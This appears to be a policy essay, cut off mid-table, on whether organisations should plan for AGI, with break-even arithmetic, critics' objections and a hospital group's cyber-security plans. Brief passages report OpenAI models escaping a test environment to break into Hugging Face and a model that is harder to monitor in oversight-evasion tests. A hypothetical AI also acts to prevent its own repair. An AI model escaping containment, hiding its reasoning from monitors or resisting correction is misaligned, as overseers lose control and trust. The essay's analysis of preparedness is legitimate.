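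The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) published a briefing paper, *Timelines and Policy Preparedness*, in May 2026, according to the Forum's page on the group. Its members argue that uncertainty about when AGI may emerge keeps delaying action, and that policymakers' task is to prepare for AGI, not to predict when it will arrive. This is a persuasive reply to a minister who wants to wait until experts agree, since they may not agree until AGI exists. But policymakers still need some prediction, because a government that thinks AGI is three years away should spend a different amount this year, and on different things, from one that thinks it is thirty years away.

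The council also published a paper in July 2026 suggesting that frontier AI capabilities may first become visible through cybersecurity, and that advances in attack and defence could serve as early indicators of how fast AI is progressing. If this is right, planners may get more warning than the premise assumes.

An early indicator gives useful notice only if somebody has decided in advance what to do when it appears. Otherwise, officials might spend part of the warning time arguing about whether the sign was real, as the disagreement over loss of control within the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence suggests. The indicator also measures capability, so it can't show how many months remain. Governments can look for such evidence in the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which the General Assembly commissioned to set out where scientists agree and disagree.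 Globethics' *A sense of urgency and the fear of the unfolding dawn* quotes the report's conclusion that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and if that gap is already growing, the warning time has arguably begun.

The premise is therefore much more convincing for some precautions than for others. A company needs only an afternoon to write down who may shut down its AI systems, so it loses little by waiting, though it also saves little. Replacing a supplier whose software runs the payroll could take a year, and a treaty with verification could take a decade. The slower progress that Hassabis wants would help by lengthening the warning time.

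### What people can usefully do now

Early preparation can be wasted if it is for the wrong threat, as the UK found when it planned for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. Hassabis, who wants urgent action, also expects "unknown issues that will only become clearer over time", Business Today reports. Waiting can also make a precaution cheaper or better. The World Economic Forum's 2017 report described the same dilemma for broadband, where a government could pay for trenches and cables immediately or wait for 5G, and for smart meters, which improve while engineers are still installing older models.

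The usual reply is to begin with no-regrets measures, which are precautions worth taking even if AGI never arrives. The council recommends these, along with scenario planning and evidence-based governance. So did participants at a September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol, held by the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that the discussion converged on actions that don't require a confident forecast, partly because the risks don't depend on AI passing one particular milestone.

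The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* shows how an organisation might sort its options. The institute assigns probabilities to three possible futures, in which AI barely improves (5%), keeps improving at its present pace (50%) or improves faster (45%). It lists 19 measures that apply in all three futures and 12 that depend on AI continuing to improve.

The institute calls the 19 measures "no-regret", but a measure can apply in every future and still cost more than it is worth, so a company would have to check the costs separately. Applying in every future also matters less than it seems to. By the institute's figures, a measure useful only in the two faster futures would still have a 95% chance of being useful, and few companies would reject an investment because of the other 5%.

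Governments can also prepare by learning what they would need. For its report *Infinite Potential*, RAND ran 17 games between October 2025 and February 2026, either in Europe or with European scenarios. In each game, players faced a plausible future in which advances in AGI had outpaced governance, and had to propose immediate and longer-term responses. RAND then collected the capabilities and plans that players thought Europe would need. The games show that governments can rehearse now, but not that the rehearsed responses would work, because the players were reacting to a future the designers had imagined.

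Research is slower but could matter more, particularly if Russell's problem has a technical solution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an international meeting in May 2026. Singapore organised the meeting to encourage investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with AI's capabilities. Revenue from frontier models had grown by more than 400% in a year. Safety research can be useful without growing that fast, but researchers have to start it well before anyone needs the results.

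### A break-even example

A company deciding whether to prepare can put these considerations into one calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparation costs £2 million and that a serious AI failure would cost the company £100 million. Preparation would reduce that loss by 30%, or £30 million. It breaks even when the chance of the failure is

£2 million ÷ £30 million = 6.7%.

Suppose the same preparation also saves £1.5 million in ordinary incidents, such as software outages and minor cyber attacks. The net cost then falls to £500,000, and the break-even probability falls to 1.7%.

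If acting late halves the benefit, preparation saves the company only £15 million in a serious failure. The break-even probability doubles to 13.3%, or to 3.3% if the company still gets all the ordinary savings. Fewer companies would then find it worth preparing, so repeated delay may eventually make doing nothing the right decision for a company that should have prepared earlier.

These figures compare preparing with never preparing. A sensible sceptic would instead propose waiting and spending the money only if a warning comes. Suppose a warning always comes before the failure, is never false, and leaves enough time to get half the benefit. If the failure is coming, the company that waits pays £2 million and saves £15 million, a net gain of £13 million. If it isn't, the company pays nothing. The company that prepares at once gains £28 million in a failure, which is £15 million more, but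 wastes £2 million if no failure comes. Preparing at once has the higher expected gain only when the chance of a failure is above 11.8%, the point at which £15 million multiplied by the chance of a failure equals £2 million multiplied by the chance of no failure.

| Choice | Break-even without ordinary savings | Break-even with £1.5 million of ordinary savings |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now, or never | 6.7% | 1.7% |
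| Prepare late, or never | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| Prepare now, or wait for a reliable warning | 11.8% | 2.9% |

The bottom row assumes that the company gets the ordinary savings only if it prepares now. At a 9% chance of failure and with no ordinary savings, preparing now is better than never preparing but worse than waiting. To justify acting now, the company therefore has to show that preparation is worth its cost and argue that the warning might not come. If a usable warning came before only half of such failures, the 11.8% threshold would fall to 8.5%, and preparing now would be the best choice.

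The probability in these calculations is the chance that the failure happens while the preparation still works, not the chance of AGI. In the earlier hypothetical example, an 8% chance that AGI arrives and a 20% chance of harm if it does gave 1.6%, just under the lowest figure in the table. The company could add the chance that AI less capable than AGI causes the same failure, which might be the larger part of the total for many companies. Including this chance strengthens the case for preparing but weakens the claim that AGI is the reason to prepare.

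Ordinary savings also cut the break-even probability by three-quarters. Most arguments about AGI would be unlikely to change a director's estimate that much. If the savings exceeded the £2 million cost, the preparation would be a no-regrets measure, and the company should buy it without discussing AGI. With savings of £1.5 million, the company loses £500,000 if the failure never comes, so the board has to decide whether superhuman machines, or lesser ones, are dangerous enough to justify that remaining cost.

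### A review, a score or a budget

If the argument succeeds, it supports at least a recurring review. The claims about limits, timing and harm only have to be credible to justify one, because a review takes a few people a few days a year. It should recur because the evidence changes. A board that considered AGI only once, in 2017, would have missed both the findings of deception and the forecasts that now put AGI within ten years. Even Ng could support a review if he thought it would show the board that there was nothing to worry about.

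A scored entry also requires someone to define the event and defend estimates of its likelihood and harm within the register's period. The statement that machines could exceed human intelligence by 2040 doesn't provide those estimates for a register that ends in 2031. An official might accept all five premises and still conclude that AGI should stay out of a five-year register, or go into the analysis of chronic risks instead.

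Spending money because of AGI needs further justification, which must be given separately for each measure. The board or government must believe that the measure would reduce the harm, that it would take too long to put in place if left until later, and that the chance of the harm is above the break-even point. Bengio argues that even a small likelihood of catastrophe requires caution and significant effort. This is a good argument for research and early work on verifying treaties, which cost little compared with the possible loss. It is a weaker argument for stronger measures, such as bringing the leading laboratories under government direction, which he discusses as one option. He also thinks AGI could bring great advances in medicine and education, so a government that slowed it down would have to count the delay to those advances as a harm.

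## The arguments against giving general intelligence a place of its own

Some critics of planning for AGI think the time and money would do more good elsewhere. Others want organisations to prepare for powerful AI but think "AGI" is the wrong heading for that work. A board that accepted only the second objection would keep the budget and rename the entry in its risk register.

### Attention for present harms

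In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment by a former academic director of CSER, quotes them as critics who would push extreme risks aside or into the distant future. Applied to a risk register, their objection has three premises:

1. Assessors and boards have limited time and money for AI.
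2. An entry on AGI would take some of it away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy.
3. Those harms have the better claim to it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the second premise on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics. Depending on the experiment,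 participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

In the first and third experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. In the third experiment, the largest, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

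This is decent evidence that a newspaper reader who starts worrying about extinction doesn't stop caring about bias. It is much less useful to a board, because a participant could raise both ratings at once, whereas a company that spends £50,000 checking its recruitment software for bias can't spend the same money rehearsing the loss of its AI systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, or to regulators' attention.

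Evidence about politicians comes closer to answering that. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim lacks empirical support, though they allow that some trade-offs may exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do little against an existential risk. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. A few American political examples also can't show what happens inside companies.

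The official documents show little sign that AGI is drawing attention away from present harms. The UK's public entry on AI does not mention AGI, and most of the World Economic Forum's 2026 recommendations on AI concern work.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. A board can do so cheaply if it starts with measures that address both. For instance, a log of what its AI systems do would help staff trace a biased decision and notice a system acting outside its instructions. The objection still applies to measures that would be useful only if AGI arrived, because the board would have to justify buying them over everything else it could buy.

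### Danger without generality

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, for which officials consulted more than 50 experts in 2023, concluded that a focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI) "may not be productive". It attributes a model's risks to its capabilities and how people use it, not to the breadth of tasks at which it matches humans, and calling a model AGI is a claim about that breadth. The paper is not a statement of government policy.

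For example, OpenAI classed its GPT-6 Astra model as "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A hospital's security team can act on that information, but learning that Astra could also draft contracts as well as a lawyer would not help them protect the hospital.

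The best reply is that a list of dangerous capabilities can include only those its writers foresee. The same officials reported that new abilities that nobody had designed appeared as models grew, although experts disputed how many of these were truly new. A system that can do most kinds of cognitive work is more likely than a narrow one to do something that nobody listed. The UK's pandemic entry allows for a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, and an entry on general capability could similarly allow for unidentified AI capabilities.

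Breadth can also make a failure worse. A company whose translation software fails can ring a translator, but if the same system also handles its accounts, scheduling and customer service, the company may lose all four at once, along with the means of organising a recovery. A critic could fairly answer that this risk comes from how the company uses AI, and that the company could count the services that depend on one system without mentioning AGI.

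In practice the officials wanted to monitor much the same things as someone worried about AGI. They listed better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy, and some ability to self-improve. Most definitions of AGI, they noted, would require these. Many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely, but the officials found too little evidence to rule it out. They wrote that a system posing such a threat would have to outpace people's precautions, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. Assessors could look for each of these without using the term "AGI".

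Swoboda and colleagues discuss a more ambitious argument, that AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and greed. On this view, people have other reasons to curb those failings, so they needn't devote many resources to scenarios about AGI. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may need the scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

### Whether anyone could recognise AGI

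Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people won't necessarily know whether AGI has been built even after the fact, partly because the idea is so imprecise. If they are right, a plan can't be set to start when AGI arrives, because people may not agree that it has.

In September 2026, people disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. According to Axios, when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Within hours Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no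 evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* said Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it agreed with his conclusion and accused independent critics of moving the goalposts.

Test results didn't settle the matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other set-up used features OpenAI had designed for Astra that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations.

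The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. At the "high" setting, which produced the 99.9%, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard set-up. At the "low" setting, it scored 98.0% with OpenAI's features and 17.5% without them.

In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure and claimed the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most real work, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could run an accounts department.

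The objection is correct that the arrival of AGI is an unreliable trigger for action. A company that planned to act "when AGI arrives" would have done so on 3 September if its directors relied on Brockman, on 6 September if they relied on Huang, and not at all if they relied on Marcus.

But assessors write their own scenarios and can make them as precise as they like, as the UK's planners did for river flooding. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise put numbers into its definition of AGI before asking anyone to forecast it. The drawback is that two companies might both give "AGI" a likelihood score of 3 while scoring different events, unless a government or industry body published a shared definition.

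Assessors can also plan around the measurements instead of the label. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores, so people who disagreed about the label could still agree on what the model had done. The standard set-up allows a fairer comparison between Astra and a rival model. A security planner should probably give more weight to the higher score, because attackers will use whichever set-up works best.

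### Slow adoption and ordinary resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out a fuller alternative to planning for AGI in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't expect AI's effects to be small. Their argument has four main steps:

1. AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it.
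2. People deploy it slowly wherever mistakes are costly, usually over decades.
3. Institutions therefore have time to limit what AI systems can do and to learn from failures.
4. Resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, is then a better defence than special measures against superintelligence.

They give a good deal of evidence for the second step. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis detector from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for no more than 3.5% of working hours. That figure is now old, but Narayanan and Kapoor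 say that the journalist Derek Thompson, writing in May 2026, still agreed with them that AI was changing the labour market slowly.

The third step depends on distinguishing capability from power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue that a capable system becomes dangerous only if it also gains the power to change its surroundings, and that people can withhold that power by giving each system the least access it needs, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. They also expect an over-literal machine, like those in Russell's examples, to fail at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones.

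Thompson disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) asks whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes his answer, which cites cyberattacks, biological risks and abilities that surprise even developers. They concede there that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They think it can, as earlier automated tools for finding software flaws did, but not by default, and they expect poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be "at real risk". They also say that governments have invested too little in resilience. The resilience they recommend is ordinary only in that it requires no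 emergency powers, since much of it doesn't exist yet.

A recent incident also weakens the first step. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a closed test environment, Axios reports, so they caused harm before anyone had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the natural remedy is tighter limits on access, which they already recommend. They also call deception by AI systems an engineering problem that developers can address through testing, but OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company said the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

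A larger difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, whereas a register calls for a reasonable worst case. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison supports including the risk at least as much as leaving it out, because the UK register includes risks far less likely than 2%, and governments had good reason to consider how they would respond to an impact until the measurements came in.

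Others expect people to intervene before AI becomes too dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, answered the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that people would have to recognise that they were about to build it and then agree to stop, and that no leading laboratory joined the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause. OpenAI did delay Astra to add safety tests, so a company can stop at a checkpoint by itself, but getting every developer to stop is much harder.

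### Commercial interest and the race

Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, regards talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The *Nature* editors also blamed such talk for encouraging countries to race. Companies benefit if investors believe AGI is near. They also benefit if ministers believe that only the companies understand it well enough to regulate it. An official entry on AGI would make both beliefs more credible and might encourage other countries to develop AGI faster.

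The claim about motive is sound. The UK officials wrote in 2023 that many of the experts who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in the models, and that most independent experts couldn't inspect how those models worked. Brockman made his 2026 remarks about AGI at a product launch, and Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers need.

It is less clear that talk of extreme risk has the effects critics describe. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about extreme risk. They add that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, and that warning of catastrophe would be a risky way to avoid regulation. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because calling a model dangerously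 powerful can make it more appealing to buyers, while calling cigarettes deadly does not. But a minister who believes that AI could kill everyone has more reason to regulate it.

Assessors should give less weight to forecasts from people who profit from them and look for evidence from people who don't, although a commercial motive doesn't make a claim false.

The danger of a race depends partly on how a government describes the risk. Ministers may respond to "A hostile state reaches AGI first" by spending money on getting there sooner, and to "People cannot stop an AI system on which a public service depends" by spending it on off-switches and manual fallbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to deploy unsafe AI, because accidents would mostly hurt the country that caused them, as with nuclear power. But their analysis leaves out military AI, where a race seems most plausible.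 A private company's internal register is unlikely to affect the danger of a race.

### What a change of wording could fix

None of these critics wants organisations to ignore AI. They differ in what they would remove from an entry on AGI, and an assessor could satisfy some of them by rewriting the entry.

| Objection | What it counts against, if correct | Would rewording help? |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms lose attention | Spending on AGI that would do more good elsewhere | No, because a new name frees no money |
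| Danger doesn't depend on generality | An entry that names AGI but no capability or use | Yes, by naming them |
| Nobody can recognise AGI | AGI's arrival as the signal to act | Yes, by describing an event that staff could observe |
| AI spreads slowly | Special measures against superintelligence | Only partly, because the dispute is also about which measures work |
| The framing helps developers or a race | Reliance on developers' forecasts, and entries about being first | Mostly, by describing the harm and using independent evidence |

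An assessor could replace an entry such as "AGI escapes human control" with "An AI system that runs several essential services acts against its instructions, and staff cannot stop or correct it within 24 hours." Nobody would have to decide whether the system was AGI, and the new entry would not depend on any company's forecast or suggest a race.

The new wording may lead readers to picture today's software and plan for an ordinary outage, in which staff take over while engineers fix the fault. That plan could fail if the system were better than the staff at most of their work and acted to prevent the repair. To cover this possibility, the assessor would need a second, harder version of the scenario that described such a system, which would be an AGI scenario even if it didn't use the term.

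The word "normal" can also mislead readers. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe AI systems to which chief executives could hand over most or all of their big decisions. If "normal" includes such systems, a board that took it to mean "much like last year" would underprepare.

Rewording can't settle which measures to adopt, because some defences against one danger increase another. A government worried about superintelligence might let only a few developers build the most powerful models, so that it could watch them closely. Narayanan and Kapoor object that many services would then depend on the same few models, a weakness the World Economic Forum also warned of in 2024. They prefer competition and openly available models, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

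They hope that both sides can agree on early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They advise governments to proceed cautiously on competition and open models, and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. A government that took this advice would have to decide what evidence should make it change course, and a risk assessment would be a sensible place to record that decision.

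## How the framing changes an organisation's security plan

An organisation writing a security plan has to decide what evidence about AI should make it change the plan. Suppose a regional hospital group runs four hospitals. It buys its patient records system from one company and its blood tests from another, and some of its scanners run on software that the manufacturer no longer updates. Researchers can look up waiting times on an old public website. The group has also given an AI agent access to its staff rotas, supply orders and appointments calendar.

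The board has £1 million for extra security this year, and three directors have each written a plan. The security director treats AI as a tool that makes existing attackers faster and more skilled. The strategy director assumes AGI will arrive in 2032, the Metaculus median. The operations director relies on capability triggers, which are AI abilities that, once measured, prompt a change agreed in advance.

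| | Attacker plan | Date plan | Trigger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | Ransomware, fraud with cloned voices, theft of records, attacks on suppliers | AI-run campaigns against many services at once, the group's own AI acting against instructions, staff who can't work without AI | AI that can break into systems unaided, AI agents that exceed their permissions |
| Assets protected first | Patient records, payments, medical devices | Clinical skills, authority over decisions, the ability to treat patients without AI | Everything on the internet, and everything the group's own agent can reach |
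| Time horizon | One to two years | To 2032 and beyond | No fixed date |
| Responsible person | Security director | Strategy director, through a board committee | Operations director, who may act between board meetings |
| Spending this year | £1 million | £300,000, with the rest saved for 2029 onwards | £700,000, with £300,000 held back for triggers |
| Review | Every year | Every two years | Every three months, and whenever a trigger occurs |

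A real board would probably mix these plans. Describing them separately makes it easier to see which choices depend on how the directors think about AI and which they would make anyway.

### What the plans have in common

All three directors want to install security updates faster, retire old systems and rehearse working without computers, but for different reasons. For example, they would all replace the scanners that run old software, at the same cost. The security director would do this because criminals look for old software, the strategy director because a far more capable AI would find every weakness in it, and the operations director because AI models can already find some of those weaknesses.

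The framing has the least effect on a hospital's manual fallback. If the records system fails, nurses need paper charts, a recent printout of each patient's medicines and a way to get blood results by phone, whether the cause is ransomware, a faulty update or an AI agent that has cancelled the wrong orders. Trying to work on paper for one shift may reveal gaps that printed forms don't fill, such as a list of phone numbers kept only in the records system.

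Other measures each appear in only one plan. Under the attacker plan, staff must ring a supplier back on a known number before changing its bank details, since a cloned voice could fool them. Under the date plan, radiologists regularly read scans without AI so that they don't lose the skill. Under the trigger plan, one person watches for agreed signals, and the operations director can spend the £300,000 without calling a meeting.

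The date plan and the trigger plan limit what the group's own AI agent can do, but the attacker plan doesn't. This is because the security director is thinking about outsiders with bad intentions, and the agent is not an outsider and, as far as anyone knows, has no bad intentions.

The framing has its largest effect on timing. With a deadline of 2032, the strategy director can reasonably schedule the last scanner replacement for 2031. That works only if the date is right and nothing short of AGI can exploit the old software before then. The delay also looks worse in the break-even calculation, because the group would spend several more years paying for ordinary failures that the new equipment would have prevented.

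### A patching example

When a software maker publishes a patch for a flaw, attackers learn about the flaw. The group is exposed from the day somebody can exploit the flaw until its staff install the patch. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten serious flaws a year affect the group's internet-facing systems and each day of exposure to one flaw carries a 0.1% chance of a successful attack.

If attackers need 30 days to exploit a new flaw and the group patches in 14, it is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, each flaw exposes the group for 12 days, or 120 days a year for all ten. The chance of at least one successful attack in the year is then

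1 − 0.999^120 = 11.3%.

Patching in three days would leave one day of exposure per flaw and cut the chance to 1.0%.

| Time attackers need | Chance of a successful attack if the group patches in 14 days | If it patches in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 0% |
| 2 days | 11.3% | 1.0% |
| 6 hours | 12.9% | 2.7% |

Risk jumps most when attackers become able to exploit a flaw faster than the group can patch it. After that, an eightfold increase in their speed, from two days to six hours, makes little difference to a group that patches in 14 days, although it nearly triples the smaller risk of a group that patches in three. Without mentioning AGI, the operations director can set a trigger for the group to speed up its patching when the attackers' time approaches its own.

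Hurried patches can also break the systems they are meant to protect. If 1% of them put a clinical system out of action for a day, ten patches a year bring a 9.6% chance of at least one such day. The group would be accepting that risk to cut the chance of an attack by about ten percentage points. This is worthwhile if an attack would close the system for weeks, but not for a scanner that no outsider can reach. The danger is real. *Chronic risk in a digital age* (BAE Systems, 2025), a commentary on the UK's analysis of chronic risks, cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a software bug caused widespread disruption without any attacker.

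Fast patching also does not help against a "zero-day", a flaw that attackers can exploit before a patch exists. Against such flaws, the group has to notice intruders, limit how far they can get and keep treating patients during the attack.

### What governments advise

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, has published some of the most specific public guidance on preparing for frontier AI. The main claim of its action plan, *Frontier AI*, is that frontier AI is cutting the time attackers need from days to hours. The plan groups 15 actions under six strategies, each with a time horizon.

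| Horizon | Strategies | What the hospital group might do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Secure, reduce, replace | Turn off services it doesn't need, patch faster, isolate or replace old scanners |
| Medium-term | Prepare, adopt | Rehearse its response to an attack, use AI to check its own software for flaws |
| Longer-term | Modernise | Buy systems that give each user and program only the access it needs |

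The agency doesn't attach years to the horizons, so the group would have to set its own deadlines. The group might also change the order of the measures. A hospital can't replace every scanner in the short term, so the agency recommends extra controls and monitoring until an old system can be replaced. The agency places rehearsals in the medium term, but a ward could hold one next week, with paper and overtime as the only costs.

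The action plan doesn't mention AGI. *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), advice to government bodies from New Zealand's NCSC, warns of a "vulnerability storm" but says that existing security practices remain the most effective defence. It says government bodies don't need access to the most advanced models to stay protected, but should confirm which executive is accountable for the risk. The agency's June guidance for staff who defend networks, *Frontier AI* (2026), is more pessimistic. It says that because AI leaves less time to patch, organisations should assume somebody will get into their systems and plan how to detect and contain the intrusion. It also tells organisations to ask their software suppliers how those suppliers handle flaws, which matters to a hospital group that depends on other companies for its records and blood tests.

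This is close to the attacker plan, and other agencies recommend much the same. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, written for organisations in Northern Ireland, also lists faster patching, dealing with old systems and having fewer internet connections among its urgent steps. These agencies share their work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. New Zealand adapted its advice to government bodies from an Australian document, and in June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint appeal. *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, quotes their view that AI "is not a future consideration – it is already here".

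That sentence counts against the date plan. The alliance also warns in its statement that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years", as interest.co.nz reports. This counts against the attacker plan's yearly review. Of the three directors, only the one who uses triggers has scheduled reviews more than once a year.

### Advice that starts from AGI

The World Economic Forum has published security advice for a world with AGI. In *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, Walden, Chua and Song define AGI as highly autonomous AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as humans, though they admit the definition keeps changing. They expect such systems to pursue goals without direct supervision. An attack that once took weeks might take hours, and attackers could time a data breach to coincide with a disinformation campaign and a disruption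 to supplies.

The combined attack is useful in the hospital group's plans because the attacker plan lists ransomware, fraud and supplier failures separately, and a director could easily assume they will happen one at a time. A group that rehearses them together may find that the same four people have to restore the records system, talk to journalists and look for another laboratory.

Most of what Walden and colleagues recommend doesn't depend on AGI. They want policymakers to understand the technology better, developers to secure AI systems throughout their life cycles, and countries to agree on common standards. They also point out that AGI could help defenders cut patching cycles from months to days. A hospital that waited for AGI to speed up its patching would leave its systems exposed to today's models.

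Some advice to aid organisations falls between the attacker plan and the date plan. In *Getting Ahead of the Threat*, an article drawn from his book on AI and security, Blake (2025) recommends that they set up committees on emerging risks, train staff to explain those risks to managers, and revise their business continuity plans to allow for AI as a cause of catastrophe. He gives no date or trigger for these steps. A committee would suit an aid organisation whose security, computing and communications staff rarely meet, since a faked message from its director could affect all of them. But without an agreed signal for action, the committee could discuss AI for years without changing anything.

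### Capability triggers in use

AI developers already use triggers to manage their own models. *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, TechInformed's article on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that developers' safety frameworks increasingly rely on "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a specified threshold, the developer must put agreed protections in place, so it doesn't have to settle in advance when that will happen.

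Choosing the threshold is difficult. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that an ability that looks advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Defenders and attackers also use many of the same skills. For example, a model that can find flaws in the hospital group's records system could help a criminal attack it or the supplier secure it.

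Governments have also reacted to new capabilities, though they had not necessarily agreed on a response beforehand. In April, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, cited Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model could find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks by itself. The agency gave senior leaders a list of questions, including how they would cope if they had to patch more often and what they had learned from their last rehearsal. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* (2026) mentions reports that US officials had begun urging large financial institutions to test such models in controlled conditions. In both cases, officials responded to what a model could do without having to decide whether it was AGI.

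The World Economic Forum's council on AGI generalised the point in July, when it proposed cybersecurity as an early indicator of AI progress. This is plausible because a break-in has a clear result and security teams already look for break-ins, whereas a benchmark covers only what its designers thought to test. It is also convenient for a hospital group, whose security staff read warnings about attacks every day but probably don't follow AI benchmarks.

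Benchmarks may still give earlier notice. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum says that in early 2025 a team of researchers predicted that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Mythos. The hospital group's directors could have learned from the forecast that much better models were coming, but not when their own website would become easy to break into.

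The operations director therefore needs signals that hospital staff can observe and connect to something they would do. She might have chosen these at the start of 2026:

| Signal | Agreed response | When it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reports that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself | Take systems that patients and staff don't need off the internet | April, with Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview |
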